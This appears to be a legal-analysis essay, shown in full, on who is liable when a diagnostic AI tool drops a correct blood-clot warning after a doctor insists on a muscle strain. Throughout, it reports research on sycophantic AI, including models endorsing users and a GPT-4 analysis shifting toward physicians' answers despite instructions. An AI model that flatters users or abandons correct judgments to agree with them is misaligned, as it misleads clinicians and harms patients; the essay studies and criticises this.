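Suppose the doctor thinks a strain is 80% likely and a clot 20% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. If an independent tool agreed in 80% of strain cases and 20% of clot cases, its agreement would multiply the odds by 4, to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of a strain. A tool that agrees with whatever the doctor says provides no evidence, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. A doctor who mistakes that agreement for an independent opinion will lower the estimated chance of a clot from 20% to 6%.

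Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University prove a general version of this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They imagine a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the AI's examples come from the real world, when the AI chooses examples that fit the user's current theory. The average belief across many such users stays the same, but each user becomes more confident in whichever theory they stated. The result doesn't depend on vanity or wishful thinking, so even a careful doctor could become overconfident in this way.

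They then tested the idea on 557 people recruited online. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and an AI offered another sequence. With GPT-5.1's default behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When the AI presented random even numbers regardless of the guess, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

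Every group used AI, so the experiment shows the difference between an agreeable assistant and an independent one, which is the comparison a design claim requires. However, the task was very different from medicine. The closest medical parallel is a tool that supports a doctor's hunch about a muscle strain by supplying articles about muscle strains.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied advice about personal conflicts. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Three experiments with 2,405 Americans compared a sycophantic AI with one that disapproved of the user's behaviour. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with one of the two. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 25% more "in the right", were about 10% less willing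 to make amends, and trusted it more.

The researchers did not include a neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. This limitation matters less for a design claim, since the alternative to a tool that defers to its user is one that raises objections.

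Some of this probably applies to doctors too. In one of the experiments, telling people that the advice came from an AI did not weaken its effect, and the effect was stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective. A doctor who consults a diagnostic tool presumably thinks it is objective. But people in a quarrel want to be right about themselves, and no scan can show that they are wrong. A doctor diagnosing a sore calf has less pride at stake, has training, and is accountable for mistakes. These consumer studies make it plausible that agreement misleads doctors, but a jury could not determine from them how often it does.

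### When an AI confirms a clinician's mistake

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the calf-pain case. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. When the AI's figure was close to an expert's mistaken one, the expert was more likely to go along with it and became more confident. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI overall but weakened this effect.

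They also describe an earlier study by Rosenbacke, in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it, and these confirmed mistakes made up two thirds of all the errors. But doctors who hear nothing from an AI also tend to keep their first diagnosis, so these results don't show how many would have changed their minds without the AI's confirmation.

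*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) found that when physicians were confident of their initial diagnosis, they searched for less information, considered fewer alternatives and changed their diagnosis less often. If the tool's agreement made the doctor in the calf-pain case more confident, it may have discouraged a second look at the leg. But the finding is a correlation, and an easy case would produce both high confidence and a short search.

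### When an AI gives a clinician wrong advice

Most trials with clinicians test whether wrong advice makes them less accurate, which is a slightly different question. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Those given correct advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI.

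*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* compared general practitioners' diagnoses of skin lesions, and their confidence, before and after they saw an AI's opinion. When the opinion was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. A doctor's confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether the tool has helped.

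The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced readers. If the mammograms were equally difficult, correct suggestions would have prevented about two thirds of the errors that even the very experienced readers made with wrong suggestions (36.8 of 54.5 points), well over the 50% threshold for "more likely than not".

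That figure, which a patient's lawyer would like to use, measures how often an AI leads a clinician to abandon a right answer, but the calf-pain doctor already had a wrong one. To compare the two situations, researchers need to know how many clinicians would have made the same mistake without the AI.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often doctors made the same errors as an AI with and without seeing its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The AI generated suggestions in every consultation but showed them in only some. When its leading suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of them 55.8% of the time if they were visible and 38.8% of the time if they were hidden. Taken at face value, these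 figures mean that the AI accounts for only 17 of the 55.8 points, or about 30% of the shared errors, and that doctors would have made the rest anyway. The difference between the two rates could also be due to chance.

In the same study, the AI raised the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

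Clinicians don't always follow AI blindly. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, had 21 endoscopists diagnose growths in 504 colonoscopy videos with and without AI. Correct advice influenced them considerably more than wrong advice, and they became more accurate overall. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no changes in specialists' notes, diagnoses or test orders suggesting that they were simply copying the chatbot. But in *Do as AI say*, physicians at every level of expertise often failed to reject inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

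### Whether the doctor would have listened

The most relevant evidence for a design claim is how clinicians respond when an AI correctly disagrees with them, and the results vary widely. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of the 499 cases where its reading of an ear image differed from theirs. Senior specialists accepted it less often (65.8%). Nearly all the accepted answers were correct.

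*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* concerned Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners corrected 86 of their errors after the AI made a correct suggestion. But in about 165 decisions, 16% of the total, they disregarded a correct suggestion and were wrong. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI reduced the average number of fractures that trainee doctors missed from 129 to 100, a fall of 22%. The reduction was limited partly because the AI also missed some of the fractures.

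The patient can therefore cite evidence that most clinicians change their minds when a correct AI disagrees with them, though the maker can respond with evidence that many don't. All three studies used images, which an AI may read better than a clinician. The calf-pain doctor, however, had examined the leg, and the tool hadn't. The doctor had also rejected the tool's correct answer once. Clinicians who do that are presumably harder to persuade than average, so the 79.2% probably overstates the patient's chances.

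Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether physicians score differently when they see an AI's analysis before answering rather than after. They gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before answering. Others answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The first group averaged 85%. The second group averaged 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first group did about 9% better.

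The AI's view did shift towards the physician's. The researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 29 cases where it had already been shown those answers, its analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 14 times. In 29 matched cases where it had not seen the answers, this happened once. The researchers ran this check only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and they didn't separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. Some of the overlap may be sensible, because a physician's diagnosis often deserves a mention.

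Even so, physicians usually gained from consulting the AI second. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This suggests that a tool can favour its user's view and still be better than no tool. So the illustration may be too harsh in assuming that the deferring tool corrects fewer errors than doctors would without it. If the deferring tool corrected 400 errors, it would still be worse than the independent tool, but no patient could show that she would have been better off with no tool.

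None of these trials randomly assigned doctors to either a tool that changed a correct diagnosis or a version of the same tool that kept it. Lopez and colleagues measured how models responded to mistaken clinicians but did not measure the clinicians' responses.

### What a log and a replay can prove

The conversation log may contain timestamps that show whether the doctor spent a minute reading the second reply or closed the window at once. If the doctor copied the tool's wording into the patient's notes, that would be good evidence of reliance. The log can't show what the doctor would have done after a different reply.

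If an expert replays the case many times with and without the doctor's opinion, the results help show what the tool would have done. Everett and colleagues saw the AI give different physicians different assessments of the same case.

In the earlier invented example, the tool drops the scan in 90 of 200 runs with the doctor's remark and in 6 of 200 with a neutral follow-up, so the remark accounts for 84 of every 90 dropped scans, or 93%. Suppose prompt treatment would have prevented the lung clot in 90% of such patients. If these probabilities are independent, the probability that the tool's agreement caused the harm reaches 50% only if there was about a 60% chance that the doctor would have ordered the scan had the tool kept recommending it (0.93 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 0.50). The replay gives a good estimate of how the remark affected the tool, but most of the remaining doubt is about what the doctor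 would have done.

The patient's lawyer could commission an experiment to reduce that doubt. Comparable doctors would work through the same case, and each would be randomly shown either the agreeing reply or one that still recommended a scan. Suppose 10% ordered a scan after the agreeing reply and 70% did after the other. Then of every 100 doctors shown the agreeing reply, 90 would fail to order a scan, and about 60 of those 90, or two thirds, would have ordered one with a better tool. The maker would object that doctors may act differently when they know they are being watched.

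The doctor's own testimony is less reliable. A doctor who is also a defendant has a reason to say they made the decision because the tool agreed, though saying so means admitting they relied on software. Doctors may also be mistaken about their own reasons. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which AI misled clinicians into nearly half of the errors they made while using it. When interviewed, the clinicians denied that it had misled them.

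In California, the patient may have another way to prove causation. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), the state's Supreme Court held that a patient can prove that a missing warning caused her injury by showing that her doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. A calf-pain patient could try to extend that reasoning by arguing that if the software had still advised a scan, even a doctor who was sure of a strain might have told her so, and she might have asked for one.

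If she claims instead that the maker should have warned the doctor about deference, she has to show that a warning would have worked. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* offers some support. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained a planted error in half of the cases. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. But the ratings came from three other models that had checked the advice, so the physicians received a second opinion as well as a warning. A general notice that the tool may agree too readily would probably help less.

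### The doctor's decision as a superseding cause

Even if the tool's agreement was a but-for cause, the maker can argue that the doctor's decision to send the patient home was a superseding cause. This is a later event so independent or extraordinary that the earlier wrongdoer is no longer legally responsible. In *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996), a tanker broke away from its mooring in a storm. The captain brought it to safety but then failed to plot its position and ran it onto a reef. The US Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the captain's extraordinary negligence was the superseding cause of the wreck, so the product claims over the mooring failed.

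The maker of the calf-pain tool has a weaker argument. The captain made his mistake after escaping the danger that the broken mooring had created. Deference is a defect because a mistaken doctor will receive agreement and act on it, and this doctor's decision followed directly from that danger. Doctors also miss clots too often for the mistake to count as extraordinary. The doctor's original opinion can't be a superseding cause either, because it came before the tool's fault.

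The maker's best argument is that the doctor had read the correct answer. Courts are more willing to find a superseding cause when someone understands a danger and disregards it. But the tool had withdrawn its warning by the time the doctor acted, and few doctors would then think they were ignoring a danger. *Lowe v. Cerner* also supports the patient, because the appeals court refused to treat the hospital staff's mistakes as a complete answer to the claim against the software company. Whether the doctor was also negligent is a separate question.

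Under Article 13 of the EU's product liability directive, a maker's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. National law may let the maker recover part of the compensation from the doctor afterwards. The patient still has to prove that the defect was a cause of the damage.

### Proof under the European directive

Article 9 of the directive lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds if the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the material in an understandable form. American plaintiffs have broad rights to the other side's documents, but courts in many EU countries have traditionally ordered much less disclosure. The patient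 never used the tool, so she would want the log, the model version, its instructions and any tests the maker ran of whether the tool defers to its users.

If the maker disobeys the order, the court presumes that the product was defective, but not that the defect caused the damage. Once the patient has established a defect, though, Article 10 requires the court to presume causation if the damage is "typically consistent" with such a defect. An untreated illness seems a typical result of a diagnostic tool that abandons correct diagnoses.

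The maker can rebut the presumption, and would point out that the doctor was wrong from the start. The directive doesn't specify how strong the rebuttal must be. If statistics like those in the illustration were enough, the maker could show that 60% of such patients would have suffered the injury anyway, and the presumption would achieve little. If the court required evidence about this particular doctor, the uncertainty would favour the patient.

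Article 10 also requires a court to presume causation when the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving it, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", and shows that a causal link is likely. The directive doesn't define "likely". It presumably means less than the ordinary standard of proof, since the presumption would otherwise add nothing, but a 40% chance might still be too low.

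The recitals give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The calf-pain patient can avoid that with a replay. Her main difficulty is proving what a doctor would have done after a different reply, which is a familiar problem in malpractice cases and has little to do with technical complexity. The words "in particular" allow for other kinds of difficulty, so a court could still apply the presumption, but the maker could reasonably argue that the legislators had a different problem in mind.

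## What the clinician and the hospital owe the patient

Suing the doctor is simpler because the patient doesn't have to guess how anyone would have reacted to a different reply from the tool. A scan on the day of the appointment would have shown the clot, and prompt treatment would probably have kept it from reaching her lungs. She mainly has to prove that sending her home without a test fell below the standard of care.

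American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what doctors customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, the private body that writes the Restatements, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) reports that it requires the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers". UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* says that customary practice informs this standard but doesn't determine it. Where courts adopt the new text, a doctor can't win simply by showing that colleagues also treat a tool's agreement as conclusive.

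Many doctors assess a sore, swollen calf with the Wells score, which adds points for findings such as tenderness and marked swelling, and subtracts two if another diagnosis is at least as likely as a clot. The doctor's confidence in a strain diagnosis could therefore legitimately have lowered the score. But doctors usually follow a low score with a D-dimer blood test, and with a scan if the result is positive. The patient's expert would only have to claim that a competent doctor would have ordered a D-dimer or a scan. The patient has a good case unless the tool's agreement excuses the doctor.

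The starting point in German law is similar. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that doctors there must meet the standard of a specialist, but that nobody has yet developed such a standard for using AI. It adds that doctors are not liable for a device's technical faults as such.

### Whether agreement counts as care

The doctor's lawyer would argue that stopping to check shows the doctor was careful. Asking a colleague does help in court. In *Even Informal Consults on ED Patients Could Come Up in Suits*, a doctor advises emergency physicians to have a colleague review the heart tracing of a patient with chest pain before discharge. He thinks this lowers the total risk of liability, although it raises the colleague's.

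According to LSU Law Center, a doctor must choose consultants wisely, know their qualifications, and rely on them only when there is no reason to suspect their competence. A language model might count as qualified if it does well on cases with a neutral prompt. But the tool gave the calf-pain doctor a reason for suspicion. If a colleague recommended a scan, heard "surely a strain", and at once agreed without asking why, most doctors would suspect that the colleague was being polite.

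A human colleague also risks liability, which gives them a reason to object. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors, warns in *If a colleague relies on your professional opinion* (2019) that a doctor whose opinion others will probably rely on may owe the patient a duty of care without ever meeting her. American courts differ on informal consultations, but according to Mondaq's *A Doctor's Legal Duty*, they are moving towards holding such colleagues responsible. The tool faces no such risk, and its maker may have disclaimed responsibility for the answer.

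If the tool merely repeats a doctor's suspicion of a strain, its answer is no evidence that the patient had one. It can still be some evidence that the doctor acted reasonably, because malpractice law judges doctors by what they knew or should have known. A second doctor might include the suspected strain in the first message and get only an agreeable answer. Unlike the first doctor, this one never sees the clot mentioned on the screen and has much less reason to suspect the tool. The second doctor therefore has the better defence, even though the tool deferred to both.

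That defence will weaken as more doctors learn that these tools tend to defer to their users. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) already describes sycophancy as a well-documented tendency of language models. A clear warning from the maker helps the maker's legal position but hurts the doctor's, because a doctor who has read it can't easily claim to have trusted the tool's agreement.

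The German interviews with trainee general practitioners show that it is natural to seek this kind of confirmation. Nine of the 17 trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* used AI to check a view they had already formed. One said that, having thought about the case beforehand, they "really just want it confirmed", and that in a hospital one would simply call the senior physician. Seven thought that general practitioners were especially open to influence, partly because they often work alone. Fourteen said that the decision remained the doctor's, and a court would take the same view.

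Most of these trainees used free applications on their own devices, and seven of their practices had no integrated AI. If the calf-pain doctor had also used a free application on a personal device, there might be no clinic contract, no clinic training and no log outside the doctor's personal account. The clinic would still be liable for its employee's malpractice, but it would know nothing about the tool.

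Malpractice law may encourage doctors to use AI to confirm their own diagnoses. *Clinical significance, challenges and limitations in using artificial intelligence for electrocardiography-based diagnosis* suggests that some clinicians have an incentive to use it this way instead of relying on it alone. This is sensible if the tool reads a heart tracing without knowing what the doctor thinks, but a tool's tendency to defer to the doctor does the most harm when it is used for confirmation.

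### A warning on the record

The tool's first answer makes the doctor's position worse. Without it, the patient's expert would have to argue that a clot was foreseeable, and the doctor could object that this was hindsight. But the log shows that a tool the doctor had chosen to consult raised the possibility of a clot and suggested the scan during the appointment. Radiologists know this problem. In a passage quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Leonard Berlin observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse the trained person who missed it.

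The doctor can answer that the tool withdrew the warning. That helps explain why no scan followed the second reply, but not why the doctor dismissed the first. A reason for dismissing it, written at the time, would help the doctor much more. Etkin and Joralemon advise clinicians to document their reasoning whenever they accept or reject a tool's suggestion. A note that the pain began suddenly during the run and was confined to one spot would show that the doctor had exercised judgment, even if that judgment was wrong. If the note said only "AI agrees", the patient's lawyer could respond by reading out the rest of the conversation, including the original warning.

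*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, one of whom worried about how documenting whether they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation could affect their liability. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists were more likely to agree with an AI, even when it was wrong, if they knew its interpretation would be saved in the patient's file.

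A doctor who disagrees with a fixed alert has to override it and leave the override on file. If the tool defers to its user, the doctor can instead object until it agrees, and the conversation ends without any disagreement. Legal pressure that makes doctors follow fixed alerts might therefore make them argue with deferring tools, though nobody seems to have tested this. Arguing with the tool would be a poor legal strategy if the log keeps its earlier replies.

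### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Real verdicts offer little guidance. Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, many of them outside health care. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an early experiment with a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analyses the answers of 1,356 of them. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a nonstandard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. They rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

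Doctors who accepted standard advice scored highest, at 5.77, and those who rejected it scored lowest, at 3.87. When the advice was nonstandard, doctors who accepted it scored 5.09 and those who rejected it scored 4.55, so doctors gained no protection by overruling the AI to give standard care.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, using answers collected in 2023 and 2024. Among 1,202 US adults, accepting standard advice scored 5.45 and rejecting it scored 4.74. The penalty for rejection shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71, though the researchers also reworded the question. They added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall but penalised rejection about as much, scoring acceptance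 6.03 and rejection 5.31.

The calf-pain doctor dismissed the first reply, which advised standard care. US participants in both experiments judged rejecting such advice most harshly. The doctor then acted on the second reply, which advised less than standard care, and participants judged accepting that kind of advice more leniently. Because the experiments tested these choices separately, they can't show which would weigh more in judging a doctor who made both.

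Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied a closer case in 2025, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had also missed the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

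| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the second row's experiment, the tool agreed with a mistaken doctor and its agreement made no significant difference, but that tool had independently missed the problem. None of these experiments tested a tool that found the problem and then agreed with the doctor because the doctor objected. The patient's lawyer would compare the calf-pain case to the fourth row, since the tool found the clot, while the doctor's lawyer would compare it to the second.

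The third row could mislead a jury about a deferring tool. Participants sympathised with the radiologist when they learned that the AI was rarely wrong in giving the all-clear. That statistic is fair only if it was measured under the conditions in which the doctor used the tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors suspect a strain in 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have clots. Under a neutral prompt, the tool clears 800 patients, including 8 with clots, so 1% of its all-clears are wrong. When the prompt includes the doctors' opinion, the tool clears 900, including 45 with clots, and the rate rises to 5%. A court should not let jurors hear the 1% figure without the 5% figure.

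In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". If so, evidence that the tool changed its answer when asked to might make jurors trust its first answer less too, which would help the doctor.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group tested whether the order of work affects mock jurors' verdicts. In all versions, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist overruled it. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's finding, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had looked both before and after, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The calf-pain doctor had formed a view before consulting the tool, which might count in the doctor's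 favor, but didn't examine the leg again after the tool mentioned a clot. A second examination would have taken a few minutes and might have found something.

All these participants read short summaries and heard no expert witnesses, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a real trial. The differences between versions are more informative, and they suggest that overruling a correct AI hurts a doctor more than agreeing with a mistaken one helps.

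### The hospital's own duties

If the clinic belongs to a hospital, the hospital answers for the doctor as an employer and can also be negligent in its own right. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that hospitals must take reasonable care to maintain safe equipment, select competent doctors, oversee patient care, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. Other states define the duty differently, and a small independent clinic may not owe it at all.

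A careful hospital would first ask the maker how often the tool drops a correct diagnosis when a clinician objects, in which version, and after what kind of objection. If the maker can't answer, the hospital could estimate this rate itself from fifty old cases with known diagnoses. Convincing a court that every hospital must do this would be harder, because deference has no established equivalent of the published usability standards that the plaintiff's experts could cite in *Lowe v. Cerner*.

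The hospital may also control some settings. It could set the tool to answer before the doctor can enter a working diagnosis, or to keep a withdrawn recommendation visible with a note that no new finding explains the change. Such choices can matter a great deal. In *Lowe*, a default start time chosen by the hospital delayed the patient's monitoring.

Staff need to know that the tool defers to its user. Training could be short. Staff would learn to give the tool the findings before their own opinion, and to ignore a changed answer when no new fact prompted it. Doctors also need time to apply this training. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that asks doctors only to check an AI's output and gives them more patients because checking is quick. Most would accept whatever the AI suggested, and they might take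 the blame for a workflow that the clinic had designed. The experiment on reading scans twice raises the same conflict, because a second reading takes time but lowers the risk of liability, as Bernstein told AJMC (2026).

After installation, the hospital is better placed than any doctor to notice the tool deferring to its users. One doctor sees a single reply change, while the hospital can search thousands of logs for cases where the tool dropped a recommended test after a message containing no new finding. It should repeat the search whenever the maker changes the underlying model. A hospital that finds a high rate of such cases and does nothing will be in a worse legal position than one that never looked, which may discourage some hospitals from looking.

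Regulation adds a little to what providers owe patients. *AI Bias Liability* describes a US discrimination rule, section 92.210, that requires health-care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination through decision-support tools. The rule doesn't specifically cover deference, but it shows that the government can give providers duties about software they didn't build. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including medical devices. Such oversight does little when the system copies the overseer's judgment, and Giorgetti and colleagues point out that Article 14 gives little detail on how to make oversight effective.

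### When the hospital asks for fewer challenges

Suppose the hospital's doctors complained that the tool argued too much. The hospital passed the complaint on to the maker, which changed a setting so that the tool dropped a recommendation after one objection. A month later, the calf-pain patient came in.

Reducing alert fatigue is a respectable reason for such a request. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a bus company declined to buy optional reversing alarms, partly because the noise would disturb its yard's neighbours. A reversing bus later hit one of the company's drivers. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for selling the bus without an alarm. It said a manufacturer can leave such a choice to the buyer if the buyer knows the product thoroughly and knows the safety feature is available, the product is reasonably safe without the feature in some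 normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks of doing without it.

The maker of the calf-pain tool would want to rely on that precedent, but the hospital probably didn't know enough for it to apply. A bus company understands the danger of a bus reversing silently, but a hospital can weigh the risk of a tool that challenges clinicians less often only if the maker tells it how many correct diagnoses the tool will now drop. If the maker had supplied those figures and the hospital had still insisted on fewer challenges, much of the responsibility should move to the hospital, but it should stay with the maker if the maker had only offered a switch labelled "fewer interruptions".

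The hospital's request was also ambiguous, and could have meant only that the tool should not raise minor matters. A maker that instead made the tool defer to doctors on everything, including a possible clot, would struggle to blame the hospital. If nobody told the doctors about the new setting, they had even less reason to doubt a reply that agreed with them.

### Contracts and the company behind the model

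The contract between the hospital and the maker can shift the cost between them after the patient is paid. The most important term is an indemnity, a promise by one party to reimburse the other for claims. If the hospital agreed to indemnify the maker for all claims arising from clinical use, it may have to reimburse the maker for whatever the patient wins from it. A cap on the maker's liability can also leave the hospital bearing the cost, because it limits what the hospital can recover from the maker after paying the patient.

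Courts read a promise to cover another company's liability narrowly when that company was itself careless. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court required the contract to say specifically that the promise covers the company's own negligence. A hospital's general promise to cover "all claims" might therefore not make it pay for the maker's negligent failure to test. A hospital with bargaining power can instead ask for a contract that makes the maker pay for faults in the tool and the hospital pay for misuse. It should also ask for notice of model changes, permission to test the tool, and logs that preserve withdrawn answers.

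Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, expect the company that offers an AI tool and the developer of its underlying model to divide the risk by contract, since both can negotiate. That is realistic when both are large, but a start-up that rents a model on standard terms may be unable to negotiate them.

The patient isn't bound by the contract between the tool's maker and the model's developer, and could sue the developer as the supplier of a component. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. The developer would argue that agreeableness doesn't make a general-purpose model defective, since it does little harm in drafting emails, and that the maker chose to use the model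 for diagnosis. This argument is strong if the developer only sold access, but weaker if it helped adapt the model for clinicians or advertised it for diagnosis. A developer that replaced the model without notice, so that the maker's earlier tests no longer applied, would also have difficulty blaming the maker.

### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose the patient proves her case against all three defendants and her losses are $1 million. The jurors assign 50% of the fault to the doctor, 15% to the hospital for poor training and monitoring, and 30% to the maker. They assign 5% to the patient because she waited a day to seek help after becoming breathless.

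In most states, comparative fault reduces her award by her own 5% share, to $950,000. In the few states that still follow contributory negligence, including Virginia, where *Lowe* arose, even 5% could bar a negligence claim entirely. The hospital is responsible for its employee's share as well as its own, so it owes 65%.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $950,000 from any one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. The difference matters most when a defendant can't pay, and a young software company may well be bankrupt by the time of the verdict.

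| Situation | Hospital pays | Maker pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, everyone can pay | $650,000 | $300,000 | $950,000 |
| Several liability, maker bankrupt | $650,000 | $0 | $650,000 |
| Joint and several liability, maker bankrupt | $950,000 | $0 | $950,000 |
| Everyone can pay, but the hospital must indemnify the maker | $950,000 | $0 | $950,000 |

Some states apply joint liability only to defendants whose share of the fault exceeds a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues describe *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold, making it liable for all the damages. The hospital in this example, at 65%, would also be liable for all the damages under that rule.

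A settlement can change how much the patient recovers. Suppose the hospital settles early for $400,000, covering the doctor too, in a state with several liability. At trial, the maker can still blame the absent doctor. If the jurors choose the same percentages, the maker pays $300,000 and the patient receives $700,000 in total. Many states also cap some damages against doctors and hospitals but not against product makers, which gives her another reason to keep the maker in the case.

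These percentages depend on jurors, who may want to blame the tool itself. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for invented accidents involving generative AI, none of them about a doctor's diagnosis. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked everyone to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of that blame went to the victim or the AI's user instead of all going to the company that ran it. In 26 answers, the victim or the user took on more than a proportional share.

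In the calf-pain case, where the user is the doctor, a juror might at first assign 40% of the fault to the doctor, 10% to the hospital, 20% to the maker and 30% to the tool. If the juror then moves the tool's whole share to the maker, the maker owes $500,000 of a $1 million award. If the juror instead divides it among the doctor, the hospital and the maker in proportion to their shares, the maker owes about $286,000 and the doctor's share rises to 57%. A judge could reduce the effect of this choice by telling jurors from the start that a fault in the tool counts as the maker's if the law makes the maker responsible for it.

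### Who should bear the loss

Traditionally, the clinician is held responsible. Only the doctor examined the leg and could order the scan, and doctors already carry insurance for such mistakes. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* reports the view that clinicians should answer for errors when they use software only as an aid. Holding them liable also gives them a reason to think before accepting a convenient answer. But it doesn't fix the tool, which will go on agreeing with mistaken doctors. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the phrase "liability sponge" for a human who takes the blame for a machine's mistakes and so shields the companies behind it.

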